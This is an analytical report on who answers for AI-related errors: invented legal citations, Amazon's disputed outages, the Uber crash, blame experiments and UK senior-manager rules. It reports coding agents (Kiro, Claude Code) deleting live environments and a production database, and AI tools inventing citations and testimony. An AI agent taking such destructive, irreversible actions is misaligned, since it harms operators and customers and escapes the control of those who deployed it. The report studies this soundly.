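The second case was a claim for £89.4 million against Qatar National Bank and a related company. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. The client had done the research himself, partly with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. One invented decision was attributed to the judge dealing with the application. The High Court took this as a sign that the solicitor had not known about the fakes, since the judge was bound to notice. It still referred the solicitor to his regulator.

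Professional bodies had been warning lawyers about invented citations since 2023, but the court concluded that guidance on its own was "insufficient". It called for "practical and effective measures" from regulators and from individual leaders such as heads of chambers and managing partners. In future hearings of this kind, lawyers can expect the court to ask whether those leaders have met that responsibility. This extends accountability to the people who decide how closely trainees are supervised and whether anyone checks their work. But the court did not specify any measures, so a managing partner could reasonably wonder whether a training course would be enough.

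Invented citations have kept appearing in the UK. Lee, a barrister, counted 76 confirmed or suspected cases by 3 September in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026). Eight weeks later, Lee published *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism ran a narrower search of published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026).

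Most people who make such errors in the UK are representing themselves, but experienced lawyers make them too. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor had cited an imaginary case to the High Court. A passage quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) traces the citation to an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

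### Rules that make someone check

After the first hearing in *Ayinde*, Haringey Law Centre's chief executive told his staff to check every citation from any barrister they instruct. This is a better rule than a ban on AI because it applies wherever the citation came from. It would have caught the errors in Lacey's brief, which K&L Gates's block on AI tools did not catch.

A rule aimed only at general chatbots would have the same weakness, because specialist legal tools also hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent in specialist legal research systems. Newer versions are probably more accurate, but in April 2026 a lawyer in a US appeal admitted using CoCounsel, a specialist legal AI tool, for a filing with false citations.

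In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association told managers at law firms to set clear policies on AI, but let the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task. Florida has since changed its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. The Ninth Circuit made the firm in *Lnu* certify its filings for two years. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for all lawyers but decided against it.

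Certification may prompt a lawyer to check, but it mostly repeats a promise she already makes by signing. In Skitka's experiment, ordering people to verify a machine's instructions made no significant difference. A firm could instead name one person to check the final version of each filing and record where they found each case and whether the quotations match. If anyone reports a false citation, the checker should go through the whole document again before the firm replies. Lawyers should also have to tell colleagues when research they pass on was done with AI.

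Software could do part of this checking, and courts could run it on every filing as it arrives. It would have to check that each reference number belongs to the case named and that each quotation appears in the decision cited. One of the invented cases in *Ayinde* had a genuine number, which belonged to a dispute about a charity's business rates, and Lacey's lawyers attributed an invented quotation to a real decision.

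Even a perfect citation checker would miss some fabrications, such as invented testimony that someone can catch only by reading the trial record. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer over a murder appeal in which ChatGPT had made up police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

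## Amazon's outages: many causes and one named error

A court dealing with an invented citation can start with the lawyer who signed the filing, but when part of a large website fails, there is often no equivalent signature because the failure depends on software, settings and instructions that many teams produced at different times. In early 2026, the Financial Times twice reported that Amazon's own AI tools had contributed to outages, and both times Amazon blamed user error.

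The newspaper relied on unnamed employees and internal documents. Amazon's accounts are public statements, and the company sells AI coding tools to other businesses. Neither side has produced the technical records that would settle the matter.

### December: a deleted environment

The first outage happened in mid-December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing division. According to GeekWire's summary of the Financial Times's report, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption to one system. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", the set-up on which the service ran. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention, and that the resulting outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

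Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "not AI". It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. The error was a misconfigured *role*, a set of permissions that determines what a person or program can do. Amazon said the same error could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

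The two accounts of this outage conflict less than the headlines suggest. Amazon did not deny that Kiro was in use but, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence". The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* adds that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but that it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected.

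If those details are right, the outage required both an overly broad role and a decision to delete the environment. As Amazon says, an engineer with the same role could have deleted it by hand, but most would probably hesitate before deleting a live system to repair it. "Coincidence" is a fair description if Kiro only carried out a step its operator had already chosen, but much less convincing if the agent chose deletion itself.

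Amazon also did not say which "user" made the error. One engineer may have set up the role, another may have approved it, and a third may have started Kiro.

The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that this outage had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in Amazon. These statements address which part of the company had the problem, but not AI's role in it.

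### March: advice from an old wiki

Amazon's retail website then had four high-severity incidents in one week, according to the Financial Times. Roytburg (2026) recounts in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that one of them kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours on 5 March. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, devoted a regular weekly meeting to the failures. An internal document for the meeting originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. The Financial Times saw two versions of the document, and the later one no longer included the phrase.

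Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". But Amazon also said that the cause was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own description unless "cause" means only the last mistake before the outage. If the tool had given correct advice, an engineer who followed it would presumably not have made the error.

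If Amazon is right, the deletion was an innocent correction, since one incident is not a pattern. If the original wording was accurate, the people at the meeting lost a useful lead. Comparing the two versions is not enough to tell which happened.

NDTV reports figures for two of the outages from internal documents that Business Insider obtained. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, which led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. Amazon's AI assistant, Q, was one of the triggers. On 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after someone deployed a change without following the formal documentation and approval process.

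The 2 March outage may well be the wiki incident, since Amazon acknowledges only one incident that involved AI, but Amazon has not confirmed this. The figures also support part of Amazon's complaint about the coverage, because about 98 per cent of the lost orders came from the 5 March outage, and NDTV's account of that outage does not mention AI.

### Who contributed to the wiki incident

Amazon's two sentences about the wiki incident are enough to identify four groups of people who contributed to it. The table separates what Amazon has acknowledged from what a reader can only infer.

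| Contributor | Documented in Amazon's statement | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The wiki's maintainers | The wiki was out of date | Someone neglected to update it, or nobody had the job |
| The AI tool's makers | The tool drew inaccurate advice from the wiki | The tool gave no clear warning about the age of its source |
| The engineer | Followed the advice | Did not check it elsewhere, perhaps for lack of time or any reason to doubt it |
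| The designers of the surrounding systems | The systems gave the error a "broader impact" than it should have had | A limit or a gradual release would have contained the damage |

The only people Amazon's statement mentions are the engineer and her team. It refers to the other contributors as a wiki, a tool and "our systems", although people maintained the wiki, built the tool and designed the systems. "User error" can therefore accurately describe what the engineer did and still leave out most of the explanation.

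Managers may belong on the list too. Roytburg cites a CNBC report that Treadwell told staff the company had not fully established "best practices and safeguards" for using generative AI, while Amazon was pushing its engineers to adopt it. A reasonable guess is that this affected what the engineer did.

Amazon has not described the advice itself, so the following example is invented. Suppose a wiki page lists the service that estimates delivery times as safe to restart at any time. This was true until 2024, when the checkout page began to depend on the service. An engineer asks the AI tool how to clear a fault, and it repeats the old advice without the page's date. She restarts the service on a busy afternoon, and shoppers in every country see the wrong delivery times.

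The man who wrote the page can say that it was correct at the time and that he has since changed teams. The tool's makers can say that they told users to verify its answers. The engineer can say that she used the tool her company gave her, which relied on the company's own documentation. The designers of the restart command can say that nobody warned them about the checkout page. All of these claims could be true, and still no one at the company would answer for the outage as a whole.

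This is an ordinary case of diffuse responsibility. Nobody behaved outrageously, and each person knew only part of what was needed to foresee the failure. A register of AI systems like Unilever's would list an owner for the tool, but probably not for the wiki page or the restart command.

Picking out the last mistake can be misleading, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose engineers make 10,000 changes a year on the tool's advice, and one time in ten the advice rests on an outdated page. The tool gives no warning in half of those cases, engineers don't check the page in half of the cases without a warning, and the surrounding systems let one in ten of the resulting errors spread. That produces 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 25 outages a year.

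Halving any one of the four rates halves the number of outages, so mathematically the engineers' rate matters no more than the other three. But some rates are easier to halve than others. To halve the engineers' rate, the company must change the habits of thousands of people and keep them changed. A few people can build a gradual release system, which tries each change in one small market first and also limits the damage from errors that have nothing to do with AI.

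### The approval rule that Amazon denies

The Financial Times reported that Amazon would respond to the outages by adding a human reviewer. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes the reported rule, which would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It also told Rogelberg (*Proceed with caution*, 2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need this approval.

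The internal documents that NDTV describes may explain part of the disagreement. They set out a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers would have to get two people to review each change, record it in an approval tool, and use an automated system that enforces Amazon's reliability rules. These requirements would apply whether or not an engineer had used AI, so Amazon could introduce them and still truthfully deny that it had made a new rule about AI tools. The requirements would not explain why the newspaper reported a rule specifically for junior staff.

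A senior engineer who has to approve changes could catch some errors. Anyone who knew the wiki was out of date would have recognised the bad advice, and an experienced reviewer would probably have stopped Kiro from deleting a live environment. Senior engineers are also more likely to know which services depend on the one a junior engineer wants to change.

But the reported rule would have had several gaps:

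- **Advice without code.** None of the March incidents involved AI-written code. If the engineer read the tool's advice and then made the change herself, a reviewer would have seen a human change and might not have known that the rule applied. The lawyers in *Lacey* missed invented citations in much the same way, because a colleague did not tell them where his research came from.
- **Skipped reviews.** The change behind the 5 March outage did not go through formal approval. Another approval would not have helped unless software had refused to deploy the change without it.
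- **Plausible mistakes.** David Loker, a vice president at the code review company CodeRabbit, described AI-written code that looked valid but rested on false assumptions about his company's systems. It might have passed a quick review, and it would have taken down the database.

Loker's example comes from *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026). Nolan also interviewed an unnamed Amazon engineer, who said people were becoming so reliant on AI that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". That is one person's impression, but it fits the experiments on automation bias, in which adding a second person did not reduce errors.

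Time is a problem here too. If a senior engineer supports eight juniors who each make five AI-assisted changes a day, reviewing them at 15 minutes each takes ten hours. At three minutes each it takes two hours, but the senior engineer, like Tom, is then approving work he has barely read. In a 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, which Nolan cites, nearly 30 per cent of senior developers said that fixing AI output took up most of the time it had saved them, compared with 17 per cent of juniors.

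Wharton's commentary *Governing AI Agents*, which treats the disputed approval rule as fact, recommends senior review for changes that affect revenue, compliance or customers. Its less prominent suggestion, to make AI tools cite up-to-date sources, seems better suited to the wiki incident. Showing a source's date takes nobody's time, and an engineer who sees "last edited in 2022" beside advice has a specific reason to check it.

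### The moral crumple zone

If a senior engineer approves a bad change after three minutes, the company gains little protection but has one more person to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it, and this protects the reputation of the system and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the criticism fell on the operators and pilots.

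The death of Elaine Herzberg is a close comparison for AI. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed her as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such crashes, found in 2019 that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

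The investigators also found serious faults at Uber. Its software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its software was driving, and had reduced the crew from two operators to one. The board concluded that the company had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators badly and done too little about their tendency to stop paying attention. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did as contributing factors.

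Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation.

Vasquez is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone because she bore real responsibility for the crash, since she could have put down her phone and braked. But the investigators named several contributors, and the criminal case held only Vasquez responsible, though she had the least say over the software, the brakes and the size of the crew. This is partly because it is easier to prove that a driver was looking at a phone than that a particular manager's staffing decision was a crime.

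The Amazon engineer fared much better. Amazon did not name her, and there is no public evidence that it punished her. She also had more control than Elish's definition suggests, since she could have ignored the advice. The cases are similar in how they were explained, with a person's mistake as the cause and the tool's mistake as background. GeekWire points out that this explanation also suited Amazon, which sells such tools.

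### How people divide the blame

Companies may not have to shift blame onto the human, because people seem to blame the human anyway. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments with 1,801 participants in total. Each participant read about a team that processed bank loans, made up of either two people or a person and an AI system. An internal inquiry then found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay, but did not indicate which member was at fault.

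Participants used sliders to divide responsibility between the two members, from 0 (none assigned to a particular human) to 100 (all assigned to that human). Some participants imagined being that human, and others judged someone else.

| Experiment | Participants | Whom they judged | Score with an AI partner | Score with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discrimination | 302 | Themselves | 48 | 41 |
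| 2: falsified information | 602, shared with the next row | Another person | 65 | 51 |
| 2: filing error | As above | Another person | 65 | 54 |
| 3: irresponsible lending | 296 | Themselves | 59 | 48 |
| 4: discrimination | 601, shared with the next row | Another person | 64 | 55 |
| 4: discrimination | As above | Themselves | 56 | 45 |

People assigned the human between 7 and about 14 points more responsibility in every comparison when the partner was an AI system. This held for both a trivial filing error and serious harm. The result is a little surprising because earlier studies found that people readily blame an algorithm for its mistakes. Nyilasy and colleagues think working in a team changes the judgement because people see the AI as following instructions and the human as free to question it.

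Their evidence for this explanation is moderate. In the second experiment, differences in how independent the team members seemed statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. But participants rated independence after assigning responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings that justified the answer they had just given.

People also disagreed more than the averages suggest. In the falsified-information scenario, scores varied about twice as much when the partner was an AI system. Most people stayed near an even split when both partners were human, but more of them took a clear side when one was an AI system, and not always against the human.

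A bigger limitation for the Amazon case is that the sliders let participants divide blame between only two parties. They could not assign any to the managers who bought the system, the company that built it or whoever wrote its instructions. Real investigators can consider these others, but may find it harder to do so when a company's public account mentions only an engineer and a tool. The participants were also responding to short, imaginary banking scenarios, and nobody's job depended on their answers.

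### Should whoever holds the permissions answer?

It is reasonable to hold the engineer responsible despite sympathy for her. Amazon gave her permission to change a live system because she was supposed to know what she was doing. If she can excuse herself by saying that the tool misled her, so can everyone else, and having permission would no longer make anyone responsible for the changes they make. Courts take a similar view of lawyers who cite invented cases in their filings.

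A memo published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) urges the company's software engineers to adopt AI as soon as possible and says it is best to judge them by long-term outcomes. The memo does not discuss blame for errors. But if good results count in an engineer's favour whatever tools she used, it seems consistent to count bad results against her.

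This reply is strongest when one person controls everything that matters. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer whom Nolan interviewed, was updating a website with the coding agent Claude Code when the agent erased the live site, including a database with years of course data. A small set-up mistake on his new laptop led the automation to treat the real system as safe to delete. He recovered the data with help from AWS. Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks by letting it handle changes from start to finish. He had picked the tool, set up the laptop and decided how much the agent could do without asking, so it makes sense for him to answer for nearly all of what happened.

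At a large company, different people make these choices. The engineer who started Kiro in December should answer for letting it work unsupervised, if that is what happened. But if the agent had "more access than expected", someone else may have to answer for that access. It is fair to hold the engineer responsible for using a permission only if she knew what it allowed. There is an even stronger case for limiting what an agent can do with its operator's permissions, which is a large part of Singapore's framework for AI agents.

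The March engineer should likewise have to explain why she trusted the advice. She might give a poor answer, such as that she ignored a warning on the screen. Or she might say that the tool had been right the last 200 times and that checking would have meant reading the same wiki. The company needs to hear the second answer as much as the first.

### Reviews without blame

Software companies often try to get such answers through *blameless* incident reviews. John Allspaw, then an executive at the online marketplace Etsy, described the method in a 2012 essay. Engineers who contributed to a failure give a detailed account of what they did, expected and knew at the time, and the company promises not to punish them for it. The reviewers build a timeline, ask why each step seemed sensible, and agree on changes to tools and procedures. Aviation has used a related approach since the 1970s, when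 NASA began collecting confidential reports from pilots about their own mistakes.

The reasoning is mostly practical. People who expect punishment leave out details, often the ones needed to prevent another failure. Most such schemes still allow punishment for recklessness or deliberate harm, so an engineer who disabled a safeguard to save time might not be protected.

Amazon has a long-standing review process called Correction of Error. In its statement on the December outage, the company said that it reviews incidents to learn from them, whatever their effect on customers. The changes it announced were broader than its explanation, which suggests that careless users were not the whole problem. Peer review for access to live systems affects every engineer who needs that access, and Amazon updated its internal guidance after the wiki incident.

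A blameless review doesn't penalize an engineer for an honest mistake, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that accountability requires possible consequences. A company can get around this by attaching the consequences to the repairs. In the invented example, one named person would have a month to find an owner for the wiki page, another would make the tool display the age of its sources, and a third would limit the restart command to one country at a time. None of them would be penalized for the outage, but anyone who missed a deadline would have to explain why. If the same failure happened again in six months, it would be much harder to call it user error.

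Reviews of this kind work less well for decisions made higher up the company. Engineers can usually trace an outage to a page, a permission or a missing limit, which they can fix themselves. They are less likely to ask why executives encouraged thousands of people to use AI tools before the safeguards were ready, especially if one of those executives is running the meeting.

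## UK financial firms: writing down which senior manager answers

UK financial regulation starts with executives, whom engineers rarely question when reviewing an outage. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a bank must record which senior manager is responsible for each part of its business, and regulators can fine or ban that manager personally. Banks are legally required to follow this regime, whereas Unilever chose to assign an owner to each AI system. But lawyers and regulators disagree about how clearly the regime sets out what a manager should do when her department relies on AI.

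### Why the regime exists

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators found it hard to punish the executives of failed banks, partly because committees had made many of the decisions. In 2013 a parliamentary commission on banking standards accused top bankers of "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Parliament responded by creating the regime, which began with banks in March 2016 and later took in insurers and most other financial firms.

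Two regulators enforce the regime. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat their customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers. Senior managers generally need a regulator's approval before they start work. The "certification" part of the regime covers less senior employees who could cause significant harm, and the firm itself must assess them every year.

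To punish a senior manager under the *duty of responsibility*, a regulator must prove that the firm broke a rule, that she was responsible for the activity concerned, and that she failed to take *reasonable steps* to prevent the breach. Reasonable steps are those one could reasonably expect of someone in her position. Parliament originally passed a version that made the manager prove she had taken such steps, but changed it before it took effect. Separate conduct rules require her to take reasonable steps to control her part of the business effectively.

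A manager in charge during a serious failure can therefore avoid punishment if she did her job properly, but showing that somebody else made the mistake isn't enough.

### One credit model, three managers

Each senior manager has a *statement of responsibilities*, which sets out what she is responsible for managing. The firm also keeps a *responsibilities map*, which shows how these roles fit together, who reports to whom and which committees make decisions. When a manager leaves, a bank must take reasonable steps to give her successor the information needed for the job. This should make it less likely that an owner leaves and nobody remaining understands the system.

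The documents have no compulsory entry for AI. Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI* describes three options the FCA has consulted on: a prescribed responsibility for AI, an addition to existing managers' statements, or guidance on reasonable steps. The regulators later told MPs that firms did not need a dedicated senior manager for AI, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. In many firms, attention will probably focus on the chief operations officer, who normally oversees technology, and the chief risk officer, who oversees risk controls, but the managers whose departments use the AI are also responsible.

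The hypothetical bank that refused Daniel a loan shows how these roles overlap. Helen runs lending, Martin is chief operations officer and Ruth is chief risk officer. Suppose the bank's credit model includes a part that matches applicants to their debts, which the bank buys from a supplier that updates it every week. After an update in June, the model stops checking dates of birth when a record is incomplete and starts refusing people because of debts that belong to someone else with the same name.

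| Senior manager | Statement of responsibilities | Connection with the model | Likely question from the FCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen, lending | Retail loans, including decisions on applications | Approved its use | Why did nobody in lending notice the wrong refusals? |
| Martin, operations | Technology and suppliers | Signed the contract and accepts the updates | Why did the June update go live without a test? |
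| Ruth, risk | Risk controls, including checks on models | Her team approved the January version | Why did the bank still rely on that approval in June? |

The responsibilities map might show that Priya, the head of credit modelling, reports to Helen, that Ruth chairs the committee that approves models, and that Martin's staff deal with the supplier. Helen could say she relied on Ruth's approval, Ruth could say nobody told her about the update, and Martin could say he is not an expert on credit.

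Addleshaw Goddard thinks a senior manager is unlikely to avoid responsibility under the regime by pointing to the colleagues in charge of IT and risk. The FCA could examine what each of the three managers did within their own area, without deciding which of them caused the fault. It would also have less reason to stop at a junior employee's error, as Amazon did in its public account of its wiki incident.

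The documents are less helpful for people outside the senior team. Addleshaw Goddard asks what role to assign software engineers at another company, or a senior manager elsewhere in the firm who understood the technology better than the person responsible for it. The bank's map does not include the supplier's engineer who removed the date-of-birth check.

These managers do not answer to Daniel, either. He can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the bank to compensate him. Only a regulator can ask Helen to justify how she ran the lending department, and it may never hear of his case.

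### A model that changes every week

The FCA itself has raised the main difficulty. Sheldon Mills, then leading its review of AI, told firms in January 2026 that the existing rules assumed systems that changed occasionally, behaved predictably and were clearly the firm's responsibility (Mills, 2026, *The FCA’s long term review into AI and retail financial services*). He asked what reasonable steps look like when a model "updates weekly, incorporates components you don't directly control", or behaves differently as soon as it receives new data.

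Ruth could not keep up by repeating her January check. If a full check takes one person three weeks, the supplier will have issued three more updates before that person finishes. Checking all 52 versions in a year would take 156 weeks of work, or more than three full-time jobs for one model.

A smaller test would be more realistic. The bank could keep 2,000 old applications, including some from people who share a name, run each new version on them before it goes live, and have someone review every decision that changed. This would probably have caught the June fault, but only if Martin's contract let the bank delay an update. If the supplier changes the model on its own computers without notice, even a daily test could miss the fault for up to a day after the new version is in use.

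Helen's monthly totals would be a poor substitute. Suppose the bank receives 7,000 applications a week and normally refuses 20 per cent of them, or 1,400. The standard deviation of that number, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is √(7,000 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 33. A week with 35 extra wrong refusals would therefore look ordinary, and Helen could miss the problem even if she read every report.

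Many firms may not understand their models well enough to design such tests. In November 2024, the Bank of England and the FCA published a survey of AI use in finance. Latham & Watkins' *Regulators Publish Third UK Financial Services Artificial Intelligence Survey* notes that 46 per cent of firms only partly understood how the technology worked and 34 per cent reported a complete understanding, yet 84 per cent had someone accountable for their approach to AI. The survey is two years old, but it suggests that firms find it easier to name an accountable person than to give that person enough knowledge of the technology.

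### What earlier cases suggest

An ordinary IT failure gives some idea of what a regulator expects from a manager who depends on a supplier. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. The supplier, SABIS, belonged to the same banking group and relied on dozens of subcontractors. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised SABIS properly.

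Abarca relied on assurances that SABIS was ready without making sure TSB had enough evidence for them. The PRA did not expect him to run the subcontractors himself. By the same reasoning, Martin does not need to control every part of the credit model, but he should know how the supplier tests its updates and should not accept "we test everything" as an answer.

Addleshaw Goddard accepts that past cases offer some guidance, suggesting that managers should understand what a new tool depends on, test it, approve it carefully and monitor its performance. But the firm thinks these cases do not settle what happens when an AI behaves unreasonably even though the manager acted reasonably.

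Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of a manager who introduces a tool that did well in a pilot. She knows it may sometimes behave unexpectedly and puts imperfect safeguards in place. The average decision time falls from a month to two days, and 95 per cent of customers get the same result as before, but the tool fails badly for the other 5 per cent and causes them serious harm. Addleshaw Goddard believes there are strong arguments that she is not personally culpable, but considers the matter arguable under the current rules.

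The answer probably depends on what the pilot measured. If the tool failed 5 per cent of customers from the start, a pilot with 200 customers should have produced about ten failures, and the chance of seeing none would be less than one in 20,000. A manager who checked only how fast the tool worked would have a weak defence. Her defence would be much stronger if the failures began with a later update and her staff stopped using the tool within days.

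### January to April: MPs ask for guidance

The House of Commons Treasury Committee began examining AI in finance in February 2025. At a hearing that October, it heard that managers may have "imperfect sight into the models" that other companies supply, according to the UK Parliament transcript. David Geale, an executive director at the FCA, told the committee that individuals in financial firms were "on the hook" for harm that AI caused to consumers.

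The committee published its report on 20 January 2026 (UK Parliament, *AI in financial services*, 2025). It concluded that the regulators were not doing enough to manage the risks of AI. It asked the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year, covering how consumer protection rules apply to AI, who is accountable for harm, and how much assurance senior managers need.

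The MPs had heard that opaque models made it hard for some managers to judge the risks, and that uncertainty about personal liability might be discouraging firms from using AI. Eight days after the MPs' report, *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reported that legal experts wanted the FCA to fill gaps in its rules that could leave managers "on the hook" for AI failings. Geale had used that phrase to reassure consumers, but the lawyers saw a risk that their clients could not measure.

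The official responses came out on 16 April. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) says the Treasury pointed to firms' existing duties to manage technology risks, and the Bank of England denied taking a "wait and see" approach. The FCA cited its engagement with firms and a 2024 document on how its rules apply to AI. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the FCA also committed to publishing examples of best and poor practice instead of new rules.

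In the same month, the government announced that it would make the regime lighter. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out plans to repeal the detailed legal provisions on statements of responsibilities and let the regulators decide what to require. The government would also take the certification rules out of legislation and reduce the number of senior appointments that need advance approval. Together with the regulators, it wants to halve the regime's burden while keeping individual accountability strong.

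Most of the reform needs a new Act of Parliament, so Helen's statement stays in place for now. The reform could help if it leaves her with a shorter document that people actually read. But statements of responsibilities would also stop Helen, Martin and Ruth from each claiming that the weekly updates were somebody else's job. The regulators would be unwise to let the statements become vaguer as banks start to use models that many departments share.

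### July: the Mills Review

The FCA published Mills's review on 6 July. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) summarises the review's view that the regime works well where AI supports human decisions. It works less well as AI systems act with more autonomy and employees supervise them instead of deciding for themselves, which makes it harder to identify who is responsible and to keep meaningful human control. In his foreword to the FCA's *The Mills Review*, Mills writes that full autonomy "seems unlikely to sit well with the current regulatory framework".

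A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) reports that none of those consulted argued for changing how the regime holds senior managers accountable, although clearer guidance could give firms more confidence to adopt new uses of AI. Mills recommended that the FCA clarify how managers can demonstrate reasonable steps and how firms should exercise accountability across connected systems.

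He left the FCA to work out what those steps should be, so *The Mills Review*, a summary by the law firm CMS, still described the application of "reasonable steps" as an open question. The gap is a little disappointing in a 147-page report by the man who had put the question so clearly in January, but his task was to advise the FCA's board and he had no power to write its rules.

### October to December: examples of good and poor practice

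On 19 October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which it updated on 1 December. The page collects examples of good practice and areas for improvement from the FCA's supervision of firms, its discussions with them and the projects in which it helps them test AI. Latham & Watkins, in an analysis carried by LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), identifies the main subjects as customers' outcomes, governance and accountability, and *operational resilience*, a firm's ability to keep working through disruption.

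Latham & Watkins tells firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples, have evidence ready and review their approach regularly. It expects the FCA to look more closely at firms' use of AI. The examples also include a warning about overreliance on AI suppliers, which O'Hanlon (2026) made the headline of his report for the insurance trade press, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*.

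Other law firms give managers more specific, though unofficial, advice. Addleshaw Goddard recommends finding out where a department actually uses AI, checking which manager the firm's documents name as responsible for it, setting limits on approved tools and reacting quickly to problems. HSF Kramer advises firms to monitor results continuously after launch and keep evidence of the reasonable steps their senior managers take. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) adds that firms should document their tests and how they fixed any problems.

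For Helen, this advice would mean asking Priya for a list of every AI system that affects loan applications. She, Martin and Ruth would then agree in writing on who tests each update, who can block it and how soon someone must tell her about a fault. She should also keep a dated record of what she asked and what they answered. She needs to know enough to recognise an answer that avoids the question, but she does not need to understand the model's mathematics.

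The FCA met the MPs' deadline and covered both subjects they had raised, but it is less clear that it provided the "comprehensive" guidance they wanted. A month later, Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, wrote that the FCA's findings did little to clarify what it expects. He is a partner at a law firm that advises on such matters, so unclear rules are good for his business. His complaint still has some force, because an example of good practice shows Helen what impressed the FCA at another firm, but not the least she could do and still be safe from punishment.

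The FCA has reasons not to set a minimum. A detailed checklist would soon be out of date, and some managers would complete it and stop thinking. The FCA also kept adding to its guidance during the autumn. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in late November, sets out what it expects of firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy AI agents in financial services.

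The FCA could give managers more certainty without writing a checklist. It could take a hypothetical case like Addleshaw Goddard's, with its 5 per cent of failures, and explain whether it would act against the manager and which facts would change its decision. Until it does something like this, it has only partly met the MPs' request for guidance on the level of assurance.

### Does personal accountability change conduct?

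Regulators have punished few people under the regime. According to figures the consultancy Bovill obtained through a freedom of information request, the FCA opened 34 investigations into senior managers in roughly the first five years. By then it had closed 11 without action, and only one had led to a penalty. In that case, the FCA and PRA fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 after he tried to identify the author of an anonymous letter. Abarca's fine followed in 2023, five years after TSB's failure.

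A low number of penalties could mean that the regime has made managers so careful that they rarely deserve punishment, or that regulators find it too difficult to prove what a reasonable manager would have done. A long investigation can damage a career even if it ends without a penalty. But a manager who looked only at the figures would conclude that a fine was unlikely.

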